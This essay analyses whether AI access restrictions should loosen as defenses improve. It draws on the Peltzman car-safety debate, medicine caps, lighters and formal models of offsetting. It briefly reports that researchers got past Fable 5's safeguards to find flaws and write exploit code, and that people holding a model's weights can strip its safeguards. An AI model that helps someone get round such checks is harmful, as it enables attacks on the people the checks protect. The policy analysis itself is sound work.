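# Rational and excessive loosening of AI restrictions as defenses improve

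## Defenses, restrictions and the argument between them

Some AI systems can help people do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks, making a pathogen, or faking a video. Society can respond by limiting who gets the AI or by making potential targets harder to damage. The two responses affect each other. If hospitals patch their software quickly, an AI that finds software flaws threatens them less, and a rule that keeps this AI from the public does less good. The rule still burdens students, companies and researchers with honest uses for the AI as much as it did before. Better defenses can therefore justify loosening a rule, but the people in charge may loosen it too much if they think the defenses work better than they do.

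Economists have argued about a version of this problem since 1975, when Sam Peltzman reported that drivers took more risks after regulation made their cars safer. *Risk compensation* is the general term for taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected.

### Hardening, restrictions and safeguards

*Hardening* means making targets harder to harm, whatever AI an attacker has. A *restriction* is a rule or company policy that limits who may build, release or use an AI capability, and its *stringency* is how tight it is. *Model safeguards* are the refusals, filters and monitoring that a developer builds into or around an AI system. Safeguards limit access to a capability and don't make the target harder to harm, although people often call them defenses.

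In biology, hardening includes screening orders to companies that make DNA, so that nobody can buy the genetic sequence of a dangerous virus. The screening works the same way whether the customer got help from an AI or from a textbook. An example of a restriction is the biology access program that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, developed with the US government and describes in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a safeguard that switches to a less capable model when a user's biology question looks risky.

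The most familiar kind of hardening is finding and patching software flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting such flaws, to only about 50 partner organizations under the name Project Glasswing. That restriction set off much of the year's debate. Fable 5, a later model for the general public, relies on safeguards instead. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation, block requests that look like hacking.

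The line is harder to draw for synthetic media. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists detection tools, public awareness campaigns and provenance records, which follow a photo from the camera through each edit. All of these count as hardening. A developer imposes a restriction when it offers its image generator only through an interface it controls and keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to itself. A watermark that the generator puts into every image is a safeguard. It helps people spot fakes, as hardening does, but it marks only the images from generators that apply it, and a forger can use another one. A provenance record from a news photographer's camera stays useful whatever software the forger has.

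An episode from June 2026 shows how easily the two get mixed up. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less guarded Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone. The company reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, and it promised the government early access to important new models and quick warnings about misuse. The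 government lifted the controls on June 30.

The explanation in this case rests on a classifier and some promises, and it would hold even if no hospital or bank had become harder to hack. The case therefore does not belong among those in which defenses improved and a government then loosened a restriction. One limit on access was removed, but another got tighter because the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests, so access as a whole did not clearly end up looser than it had been on June 9.

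The confusion does more damage when an analyst estimates how much protection would remain after a restriction is lifted. Hardening would remain, since a hospital that has installed a patch keeps it no matter what AI companies release next. But safeguards may disappear along with the restriction because, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, small teams that have a model's weights can often strip its safeguards cheaply. If a company publishes the weights because its safeguards are good, it gives others the means to remove the safeguards that justified publishing.

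Reported improvements in safeguards can partly reflect looser restrictions. Anthropic says its newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60 percent fewer false alarms, and attributes part of the drop to its decision to let users search for software flaws, though not write exploits for them. That part of the drop doesn't show that the filter became more accurate.

### How much weight each should carry

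Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, want most of the effort to go into what they call resilience, which covers both hardening and recovery after an attack. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that nonproliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands, is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons have a physical chokepoint because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, since the core methods are well known and rivals can catch up within months. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to license models, restrict openly published weights and control access to commercial systems, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls.

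Their best evidence comes from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies responded by paying people who reported flaws, building better browsers and operating systems, and improving their patching, not by restricting access to computers. For years, automated tools have been better than humans at finding certain flaws. Anyone can download these tools, and defenders, who know their own systems better than outsiders do, have used them well.

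This history is only partly reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that for a while 15-year-olds could take down major websites, and they accept that limiting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. The history is also about software, so they need a different argument for biology. They argue that an attacker who has learned what to do must still get materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can put obstacles at each of those steps. But this argument depends on obstacles that governments could build, and Kapoor and Narayanan complain in their essay that American governments have been slow to build them.

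Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also opposes trying to contain capabilities indefinitely, but she sees a specific role for restrictions. She begins by noting that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any given level of performance gets cheaper. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. A restriction on a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, therefore has to cover more people every year and catches fewer of them.

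A restriction can give society more time. Toner calls this time the *adaptation buffer*, the period between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available. During this period, society knows what is coming and can strengthen its defenses. She sees two ways to lengthen it. Developers can hold back open releases for a while, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous capabilities, so that defensive work starts sooner. She does not promise that this will be enough, because AI might advance too fast, or someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

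For hacking, the buffer looks short. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) estimate that open-weight models usually lag the frontier by about eight months. They support the buffer but list its drawbacks: useful products arrive late, outsiders cannot easily check what a company says about its own model, and only some organizations get the technology. They also warn against wasting the buffer, citing China's experience with Covid-19. Strict controls kept the virus down for about two years, but China's vaccines were less potent than the Western mRNA ones, and too few vulnerable elderly people took them. When the controls ended, a wave of deaths followed.

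Toner argues that a restriction loses value as the capability it covers spreads, even if nobody improves defenses. A government might therefore sensibly drop a rule that no longer keeps the capability from anyone, even though the danger is as high as ever. To an outside observer, this could look just like a response to better defenses, which makes decisions to loosen restrictions harder to judge.

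Bernardi and colleagues don't choose between the two approaches. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Restrictions and safeguards act on the first two steps. Adaptation, as they call it, acts on the other three and takes as given which capabilities exist and who has them. If a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's staff, for example, the company can make staff addresses harder to find, train people to recognize the emails, or limit what a thief could do with one stolen password. Hardening is a large part of adaptation, which also includes criminal penalties and, in an extreme case, rerunning an election.

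They call adaptation a complement to limits on capability, but the word covers two different claims. One is that limits make adaptation more useful, because a staged release gives people time to prepare. The other is that adaptation makes limits less necessary, because they say it offers a better chance of getting the benefits of openly released models while reducing the harms. Economists would call the second relation substitution. Both claims can be true, because restrictions can be most valuable while defenses are being strengthened and less valuable afterward.

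In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for keeping limits firm. He would like the law to require screening of DNA orders, but writes that screening is "a complement to guardrails on AI systems, not a substitute." He reasons that attackers have the advantage in biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while people must organize detection, vaccines and treatment for huge populations very quickly. Better technology might one day change this, he says, "but until then, preventative safeguards will be our main line of defense." He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defense might keep up if society invests in it.

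Amodei and his opponents are partly talking about different things. Kapoor and Narayanan take their strongest evidence from software, while Amodei takes his from disease, so both sides could be right about their own examples.

### Loosening by the right amount

None of these writers thinks restrictions should stay the same whatever happens to defenses. Even Amodei, who argues for firm limits, would keep them only until conditions change. The writers disagree about how much to loosen a restriction when a defense removes part of a risk, and about how anyone would know that the loosening had gone too far.

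The answer depends on *actual protection*, the share of expected harm that a defense removes in use, after attackers adapt. A patch protects nobody until people install it, and an attacker turned away by one DNA company may try another. Decision-makers act on *perceived protection*, the share of expected harm they believe the defense removes, but how much harm to expect depends on actual protection.

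*Rational offsetting* means loosening restrictions by the amount that actual protection justifies. A restriction is worth tightening only while the extra harm it prevents exceeds the extra burden it imposes. Better defenses leave less harm to prevent, so tightening stops being worthwhile sooner. *Excessive compensation* means loosening further than that because perceived protection exceeds actual protection. This misperception is part of the definition, so officials who understand the defenses but loosen too far to please an industry are making a different mistake, which better information about defenses would not correct.

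Suppose two governments require approval before a company releases an AI model with strong biology skills. Both introduce DNA screening, believe it removes 80 percent of the expected harm, and exempt the same models from approval, which is exactly as much loosening as 80 percent protection would justify. The belief is correct in one country, but in the other, attackers turn to suppliers that do not screen, and the true figure is 30 percent. The first government has offset rationally and the second has compensated excessively. The size of the rule change does not distinguish the two cases, because it was the same in both countries.

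The opposite error, which could be called *excess stringency*, is to keep a restriction too tight after real hardening. Officials may underrate a defense or never revisit the rule. This harms everyone with a legitimate use for the AI, including some defenders. Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders can use frontier models to fix bugs before they release their software, while attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models where dedicated teams watch for abuse. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that ever-tighter limits may draw money and political attention away from patching, though it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. If either argument is correct, a restriction that stays too tight can slow the hardening that would justify loosening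 it.

Something like this happened with encryption. The US government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled the controls back, and encryption went on to secure online banking and commerce. The case does not fit the definition exactly, because the controls held back an improvement in defenses rather than outlasting an earlier one.

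## Full and partial offset in car safety

Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied drivers rather than governments. In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required carmakers to install seat belts for every occupant, impact-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels, according to the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Engineers had estimated how many lives these devices would save, but Peltzman concluded from the death statistics that those savings had not occurred.

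### Why a driver might speed up in a safer car

The engineers assumed that people would drive a safer car exactly as they had driven the old one. Peltzman argued that drivers want what he called "driving intensity", meaning speed, thrills and so on, and accept a higher chance of dying to get it. A device that protects them in a crash reduces the added risk of driving faster, which gives them a reason to speed up, just as shoppers usually buy more of a product when its price falls.

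The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Automobile Safety Regulation* models this choice. Driving intensity equals the quality of the car's safety features multiplied by the accident risk the driver accepts. The driver's satisfaction is (1 − risk) × intensity. With safety features at 1, the driver's best choice is to accept a 50 percent risk, which gives an intensity of 0.5 and a satisfaction of 0.25. The chapter uses unrealistically high risks to keep its graphs readable.

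When the safety features double to 2, the driver's satisfaction becomes (1 − risk) × 2 × risk, which still peaks at a risk of 50 percent. The driver therefore doubles intensity to 1, using the whole safety gain to go faster, and runs the same risk as before. An engineer who held intensity at 0.5 would predict that the risk falls to 25 percent.

Economists explain the result with two effects. Because driving faster now adds less risk, the driver speeds up and accepts some extra risk in return (the substitution effect). The better car also makes the driver better off, much as extra income would, and people with more income want both more speed and more safety (the income effect). The two effects push risk in opposite directions, and here they cancel exactly.

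If a driver's satisfaction is (1 − risk)^c × intensity^d, the best level of risk is d/(c + d), which doesn't depend on the car's safety features. A driver with these preferences would fully offset any safety device, however good. This result comes from the formula, not from any fact about drivers, and other preferences give other answers. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, show that a driver who gets an airbag might take all of the benefit as safety, all of it as speed, or some of each. A driver could also end up less safe than before. Theory doesn't settle which of these happens, so the question has to be answered with data.

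### What Peltzman found

Peltzman used published national death figures and economic and other variables. He and Strong describe the method in an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. A research assistant used statistics to estimate what the death rate would have been without the regulation, so that Peltzman could compare it with the actual rate. The assistant couldn't find any benefit from the regulation.

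The engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would be 20 percent higher without the devices, which means the devices should cut deaths by about 17 percent. Peltzman concluded that offsets were "virtually complete", so regulation had not reduced deaths. His time-series data, which followed deaths from year to year, suggested that regulation had saved some car occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more nonfatal accidents. The Fraser Institute also lists motorcyclists among those harmed. Peltzman's cross-section data, which compared places, did not show this shift, though retellings often leave that out.

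Peltzman's own accounts differ a little. In the interview, he recalls that the rules caused more accidents but milder ones, and left the number of driver deaths unchanged. That would mean drivers traded away their own safety gain for speed. In the 1975 article, occupants' deaths fell while pedestrians' deaths rose, which would mean drivers kept part of the benefit and the rest was offset by deaths outside the car. Peltzman (1975) is more cautious in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, a monograph published that December, and describes the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase" in risk-taking.

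### The offset share

The *offset share* is the fraction of a defense's expected safety gain that changed behavior cancels:

offset share = 1 − (realized reduction ÷ reduction expected with unchanged behavior)

Suppose engineers expect a device to cut deaths by 20 percent if nobody drives any differently, and deaths fall by 15 percent. The offset share is 1 − 15/20, or 25 percent, which means that changes in driving cancelled a quarter of the expected gain. An offset share of 0 means that the device cut deaths by as much as the engineers expected, 1 means that it did not reduce deaths at all, and a figure above 1 means that it increased them. The share can also be negative, if a device makes people drive more carefully.

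Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, describes an experiment in which drivers in a stationary car judged the last moment at which they would cross in front of an oncoming one. The experimenters could switch the stationary car between normal and weak acceleration. Normal acceleration gave drivers an extra 0.50 seconds of safety margin, and they responded by accepting gaps 0.37 seconds shorter. That is an offset share of 74 percent, at least when measured in seconds of margin. The same people were tested under both settings, so differences between cautious and reckless drivers can't explain the result.

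National death statistics are much harder to use because the formula attributes the whole shortfall to drivers, whatever caused it. If engineers overrate a device, the offset share comes out positive even when nobody has changed how they drive. Peltzman's "virtually complete" offset has a similar problem because it also includes people's demand for safety without regulation. Some buyers would have wanted safer cars anyway, so the law added less than the engineering studies implied, even if no one drove faster.

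### The critics

In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Leon Robertson argued that Peltzman's assumptions, model and data did not support his conclusions. Robertson thought the death rates were too aggregated and some of the proxy measures were inappropriate. When he dropped the proxies he considered distorting and accounted for the involvement of cars and motorcycles, the model's results favored regulation.

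In a much larger follow-up study, *Automobile safety regulations and death reductions in the United States*, Robertson (1981) used data on 236,000 vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, and estimated that the federal standards had prevented about 37,000 deaths in those years. The cars that met the standards also had somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. This counts against Peltzman's account, in which people drive regulated cars faster and so should hit more of them. Robertson adjusted for the type and age of the vehicle, but more careful people may have bought the regulated cars.

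Economists using methods closer to Peltzman's also got different answers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset in time-series data, but concluded that the devices' engineering effects "appear to swamp" it. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model on a richer data set and found little or no evidence of offset. If similar models can produce nearly full offset, a little offset or none, depending on the data and variables, none of these results deserves much confidence on its own.

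Winston and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by following individual drivers. They surveyed 1,307 people in Washington State and matched them to official accident records for 1992 to 1996. In that time, 271 of these drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Safety-conscious people were more likely to buy cars with these devices, so the researchers modeled purchases and accidents together. Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and the researchers concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

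That conclusion is too strong for the data. The sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The study estimated that airbags cut the chance of such an injury by 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percent. In a footnote, the researchers compare this with a government prediction of up to 40 percent, which would put the offset share at about half. But earlier in the same article they give the government's prediction as 20 percent for injuries and up to 40 percent for deaths. Measured against 20 percent, the offset share is zero. They concede that they can't rule out partial or complete offset, and the standard error is too large to rule out zero offset either. The study also didn't measure driving behavior directly. *Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) overstates the strength of this evidence by citing the study among those that tend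 to find strong evidence of offset.

A better test came from Munich, where researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without antilock brakes. An earlier analysis had predicted that fitting every car in Germany with these brakes could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. In the taxis, some types of crash became rarer and others more common, but the total number did not change. Drivers with antilock brakes seemed to take less care on snow and ice. According to Science Serving Society, the extra crashes were milder than those the brakes prevented, so the brakes still reduced harm. The offset share was about 1 for the number of crashes and lower for the damage they did. The gap was wider in stock-car racing, where a mandatory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers while accidents per race increased, according to a 2010 study cited by the Fraser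 Institute.

Researchers still disagree about seat belts. Science Serving Society estimates their offset share at between −20 and 10 percent, or effectively zero. When governments made belts compulsory, deaths fell about as much as predicted once the predictions accounted for who had started wearing them, and field studies found that drivers required to wear belts drove no differently. Maheshri and Winston (2026) are more skeptical of belts in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*. They write that crash tests and police accident reports suggest that wearing a belt cuts deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of whole populations put the figure at around 10 percent.

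Riskier driving probably offset much less than 78 percent of the expected gain. That figure comes from comparing a 10 percent reduction with the 45 percent from one set of crash tests and treating the whole gap as offset. Maheshri and Winston also attribute the gap to selection, because careful people are more likely to wear belts and police reports contain only the trips that ended in a crash. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, whose 2003 study of state belt laws is one of the population studies, found no evidence that belts changed how people drove.

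On balance, the evidence favors partial offset, ranging from close to none for belts to a good deal for brakes. It does not support Peltzman's claim of nearly complete offset for the 1960s rules as a whole. Nor does it support *risk homeostasis*, the idea that people adjust their behavior to hold perceived risk at a preferred level, which would tend to produce full offset wherever they judge the risk correctly. Outside traffic, *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* reports that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that this compensation was "at best partial."

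Peltzman is now fairly relaxed about his original estimate. He calls the article "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who submitted it today to redo it. He also says that his critics accept the theory and dispute only the size of the response, which is true of Crandall and Graham but not of Robertson.

### When people compensate

In a lecture to a world conference on injury prevention in New Delhi in 2000, James Hedlund reviewed the theory of risk compensation and the evidence for and against it. He gave four conditions for expecting it: people must know the safety measure is there, feel its effect on them, have a motive to change their behavior, and have enough freedom to change it.

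These conditions partly explain the difference between brakes and belts. A driver notices better brakes at every stop and can use them to follow the next car more closely, and a taxi driver has an obvious reason to arrive sooner. A belt doesn't change how the car handles. Few drivers know about the side-guard beams inside their car doors, so Science Serving Society predicts almost no response to them. Traffic or strict policing can also prevent a driver from speeding up.

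People respond to the danger they notice, which may not be the danger they are in. When Sweden and Iceland switched from driving on the left to driving on the right, people expected more deaths for a while. Traffic deaths dropped substantially in both countries, presumably because everyone was nervous. Painted crosswalks seem to have had the opposite effect. In a five-year American study, cars hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crosswalks and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but even after allowing for that, the rate was about twice as high. Science Serving Society suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel safe although approaching drivers had not become any more careful. If so, the offset share was above 1, and the pedestrians had misjudged their protection. (Cities may also have painted the more dangerous crossings, which would account for some of the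 difference.)

### Medicine caps and cigarette lighters

The economist W. Kip Viscusi looked for this kind of misjudgment in the home. In 1972 the US Food and Drug Administration required protective caps on aspirin and certain other drugs. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), Viscusi found that the caps had no significant effect on aspirin poisonings among children, while poisonings from painkillers in general shifted upward. He concluded that the rule led to 3,500 additional painkiller poisonings a year among children under 5.

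Viscusi blamed parents' behavior. Some left the caps off because they were hard to open, and others let children get nearer to "child proof" bottles. Parents also grew less careful with medicines that had no protective cap. He called this the *lulling effect*.

Some of these behaviors are better evidence of a mistake than others. A parent who leaves the cap off because it is a nuisance may understand the danger. Becoming careless with an unprotected bottle is harder to defend, because the new caps didn't make that bottle safer. In a follow-up, *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation*, Viscusi lists misperception as one of three possible causes, along with weaker precautions and the spillover to other products. He admits that he can't separate the rule's precise contribution from other changes in behavior.

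The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) judged the caps much more favorably. Its staff estimate in *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* that caps on aspirin and prescription medicines saved about 700 children, after accounting for the general decline in accidental child deaths and for changes in how much medicine people used. The Los Angeles Times' *Child-Resistant Packaging a Proven Lifesaver* (1996) reported a CPSC study that credited the caps on prescription drugs with a 45 percent fall in yearly child deaths. The CPSC enforces the rule it was judging, but its findings and Viscusi's can both be right, because the agency counted deaths from medicines that had the caps, while Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which children survive, and included medicines without caps.

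Child-resistant lighters turned out differently. Before a standard for them took effect in 1994, the head of the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned parents against "being lulled into a sense of security". Viscusi and Cavallo (1994), in *The Effect of Product Safety Regulation on Safety Precautions*, had 200 people try such lighters. The participants did become less cautious, and parents' ratings of the danger from lighters fell by 38 percent. But Viscusi and Cavallo found no clear-cut evidence that people had overestimated the protection. They projected that the design would reduce injuries to children by 50 to 85 percent, even with parents taking less care.

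Later data fit that projection. Smith, Greene and Singh (2002), in *Study of the effectiveness of the US safety standard*, collected fire department records from 1997 to 1999 to find what share of the fires children started with lighters involved those under 5. HealthDay's *Tighter Fire Safety Standards Prove Matchless for Kids* (2002) reports that they found a 58 percent reduction in lighter fires started by children under 5. Parents had become less worried about lighters, with good reason.

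### Why a large offset need not be a mistake

The driver in the textbook model knows exactly how much protection the new car gives and offsets all of it, so the offset share is 100 percent. This driver's satisfaction was 0.25 in the old car. Driving the safer car in the old way would raise it to 0.375. Driving twice as intensively is the best possible choice, because it raises satisfaction to 0.5. A rule that forced this driver to slow down would prevent accidents but leave the driver worse off by their own standards.

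Even a small offset can result partly from a mistake. Suppose a driver thinks that antilock brakes work as well on ice as on a dry road, and speeds up enough to cancel 25 percent of the brakes' benefit. With accurate information, the same driver might have canceled only 10 percent. The false belief would then account for 15 of the 25 percentage points.

In Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz's model, people weigh the advantage of a risky activity against the chance of harm and choose the level of risk they prefer, but the chance they perceive can differ from the actual one. Someone who underestimates the chance of harm takes more risk than they meant to, even though their preferences haven't changed. This leaves them worse off by their own standards, unlike the textbook driver, who judges the risk correctly.

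An offset share above 1 is a stronger sign of a mistake, but not proof of one. Viscusi thought it would be difficult for a safety measure to backfire on people who judged their risks accurately, and easier to imagine with people who misjudged them. Winston and colleagues, however, allow for a well-informed driver who chooses to end up less safe. The offset share measures only how much behavior changed the outcome, so showing that a driver, or a policymaker who loosens a rule, made a mistake also requires evidence about what they believed.

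The analysis so far leaves out people outside the car. A pedestrian gets no protection from the driver's seat belt and saves no time when the driver speeds. If safer cars lead to faster driving and more pedestrian deaths, as Peltzman thought, a fully informed driver can be better off while the public as a whole loses. Telling such a driver the truth about seat belts wouldn't slow them down, because they already know it. Speed limits, or making drivers pay for the injuries they cause, might help.

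## How far restrictions should fall when defenses improve

Unlike a driver, who can choose a speed without thinking about pedestrians, a government that restricts AI is supposed to count the harm to everyone and the burden its rules put on honest users. A small model can illustrate how far such a government should loosen a restriction when defenses improve. The model's numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

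### An illustrative model

Suppose an AI capability would cause 100 units of harm a year if society had neither defenses nor restrictions. A defense removes a share h of that harm. A restriction with stringency r multiplies whatever remains by e^(−r), so a stringency of 1 lets through about 37 percent of the remaining harm and a stringency of 2 about 14 percent:

harm = 100(1 − h)e^(−r)

The restriction also imposes a burden of 10r² on honest users. A light rule burdens them little, and each further step adds more burden than the last. The government wants to minimize the sum of harm and burden.

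Tightening the rule slightly prevents harm at a rate of 100(1 − h)e^(−r) and adds burden at a rate of 20r. (These are the derivatives of the two terms.) Tightening is worthwhile until the two rates are equal:

100(1 − h)e^(−r) = 20r

With no defense, this happens at r = 1.33. Harm is then 26.5 and the burden is 17.6, for a total of 44.1.

Suppose society gets a defense that removes half the harm. If the government keeps its rule unchanged, harm falls to 13.3 and the total to 30.9. But the rule now prevents only half as much harm for the same burden, so the government can do better by loosening it. With h = 0.5, the best stringency is 0.96. Harm then rises to 19.2, the burden drops to 9.2, and the total is 28.4. The offset share, the part of the expected safety gain that the looser rule cancels, is about 45 percent, even though loosening the rule was not a mistake.

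The government might also be wrong about the defense. The table keeps actual protection at 50 percent and changes what officials believe.

| Case | Stringency | Harm | Burden | Total | Offset share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1.33 | 26.5 | 17.6 | 44.1 | – |
| 50% protection, rule unchanged | 1.33 | 13.3 | 17.6 | 30.9 | 0% |
| 50% protection, believed 50% | 0.96 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 28.4 | 45% |
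| 50% protection, believed 80% | 0.57 | 28.4 | 3.2 | 31.6 | 114% |
| 50% protection, believed 20% | 1.20 | 15.0 | 14.5 | 29.5 | 13% |

Officials who believe the defense gives 80 percent protection set restrictions at the level that would be right if it did. They expect 11.3 units of harm but get 28.4, more than the country suffered before it had the defense. The looser restrictions offset 114 percent of the defense's benefit. Of that, 45 percentage points would have been justified under an accurate belief, and the false belief accounts for the other 69. In this example, believing in more than about 76 percent protection raises harm above its starting level.

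The total still falls, from 44.1 to 31.6, because honest users are free of most of the burden. So a rise in harm after a government loosens a rule doesn't prove that the country is worse off than before the defense arrived. In this example, the country would be worse off only if the government believed the defense gave more than about 97 percent protection. But the officials would have kept more of the gain by leaving the old rule in place.

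Underrating the defense is a less serious error than overrating it by the same amount. When the defense actually gives 50 percent protection, officials who believe it gives 20 percent end up 1.1 units above the best possible total, while those who believe it gives 80 percent end up 3.2 units above it.

Overconfidence does worse here because the overconfident officials make the larger proportional error, so the result is not a general rule. Stringency depends on how much risk officials think is left. Half the risk is actually left, so officials who think it is a fifth are wrong by a factor of 2.5, while officials who think it is four fifths are wrong by a factor of only 1.6. If the overconfident officials were also wrong by a factor of 1.6, they would believe protection was 69 percent, and the total would be 29.3, slightly better than for the underconfident officials. The model also treats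 100 units of harm as exactly ten times as bad as 10. If large harms are worse than that, for example because they overwhelm hospitals or destroy institutions, overconfidence is more harmful than the model shows.

### When full offset is the right answer

The 45 percent depends on the assumption that each step of tightening burdens people more than the last. Suppose instead that every step costs the same, so that the burden is 20r. The government should then tighten until

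100(1 − h)e^(−r) = 20

The left side is the harm. The best policy leaves harm at 20 however much the defense protects, as long as the government still needs some restriction to bring it that low. When protection rises from 0 to 50 percent, the best stringency falls from 1.61 to 0.92 and harm stays at 20, so the offset share is 100 percent.

Harm ends up unchanged, but the total falls from 52.2 to 38.3, and all of that gain goes to honest users. In the first version of the model, loosening offset only part of the defense's reduction in harm, because each further step brought less benefit as the rule got lighter, which gave the government a reason to stop early. Here every step brings the same benefit, so the government no longer has that reason.

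Mistakes are more dangerous in this version. Officials who believe defenses provide 80 percent protection would abolish the rule. If the actual protection is 50 percent, harm rises from 20 to 50, an offset share of 400 percent. The total is then 50, only slightly below the initial 52.2.

A government can offset better defenses by loosening a restriction only until the restriction is abolished. After that, any further improvement in the defense reduces harm by its full amount. At 90 percent actual protection, harm is 10 with no restriction.

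### When informed people offset more than everything

Accurate beliefs can even lead to more harm than before. The economist Phil Trammell shows this in *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) with a model of an AI company that chooses C, which represents how capable its AI is and how widely the company deploys it. S is the amount of safety work that people outside the company have done. This work makes the AI itself safer, so it isn't hardening, but the same mathematics applies to anything that makes a given capability less likely to end in disaster.

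The chance that no catastrophe happens is e^(−C/S). If the world survives, the company gets C + k, and if not, it gets 0. The constant k is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. The company therefore maximizes

(C + k)e^(−C/S)

A small increase in C raises the payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The company stops raising C when the two rates are equal, at C = S − k.

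When k = 1 and S is 2, the company chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61 percent. When safety work doubles to S = 4, the company chooses C = 3, and the chance of survival falls to 47 percent. If it had kept C at 1, the chance would have risen to 78 percent. Measured by the risk of catastrophe, the offset share is about 178 percent. Yet the company knows all the odds, and its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89, whereas keeping C at 1 would have raised it only to 1.56.

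The result depends on k. If k is 0, the company doubles C whenever S doubles, and survival stays at 37 percent, much as the textbook driver in the last section kept the same risk in a safer car. If k is positive, the company has something to lose even without AI, so it holds back more when the technology is dangerous and has more room to increase C when the technology improves. With k = 1 and S = 1, it deploys nothing, and survival is certain. Trammell compares this to flying. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer planes would crash than do today.

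He explains the logic with carrots and potatoes. When carrots get cheaper, a shopper who treats the two as interchangeable (substitutes) buys more carrots and fewer potatoes. A shopper who wants a fixed mix for a stew (complements) buys more of both. Safety work acts like a drop in the price of carrots, because the company gives up less survival for each unit of capability. A positive k makes capability and survival more like substitutes, so the company chooses so much capability that it ends up with less survival.

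#### Mistakes in Trammell's model

A company that always thinks the world is twice as safe as it is will take too much risk, but it won't necessarily respond worse to new safety work. It acts as if S were twice its true value, so it chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1, survival is 22 percent at S = 2 and 17 percent at S = 4. Both figures are much lower than for a well-informed company, but survival falls as S rises for both companies.

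Overrating the *improvement* magnifies the response. Suppose the company thinks safety grows with the square of S, so it treats a doubling of safety work as a quadrupling. It then raises C from 3 to 15, and survival drops from 22 percent to about 2 percent. Underrating the improvement would weaken the response. To determine whether a new defense caused excessive loosening, an analyst therefore needs to find out what officials believed about that defense, not just whether they were generally too relaxed about AI.

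#### Benefits that run out

Trammell's starting model lets the company gain without limit from more capability, an assumption he calls unrealistic. Suppose instead that raising C above 3 brings no benefit. The company reaches that level when S is 4. If safety work doubles again to 8, the company has no reason to raise C further, and the chance of survival recovers from 47 to 69 percent. Over the whole range of S, survival starts at 100 percent, falls, and then rises.

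Aircraft seem to have followed this path. Early improvements led people to start flying, which led to crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because passengers gain very little from reckless flying. Trammell expects riskier behavior to offset more of the safety gain where people are holding back a lot, as in stock-car racing, where going slightly faster can win the race.

A commenter on Trammell's post doubted that AI companies were holding back at all, in which case safety work would be purely good. Trammell largely agreed about 2024 but expected them to hold back more as AI became more capable and dangerous. Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos Preview from the general public suggests that this has begun. Trammell still thinks offsets are usually partial, because benefits run out and people need time to respond.

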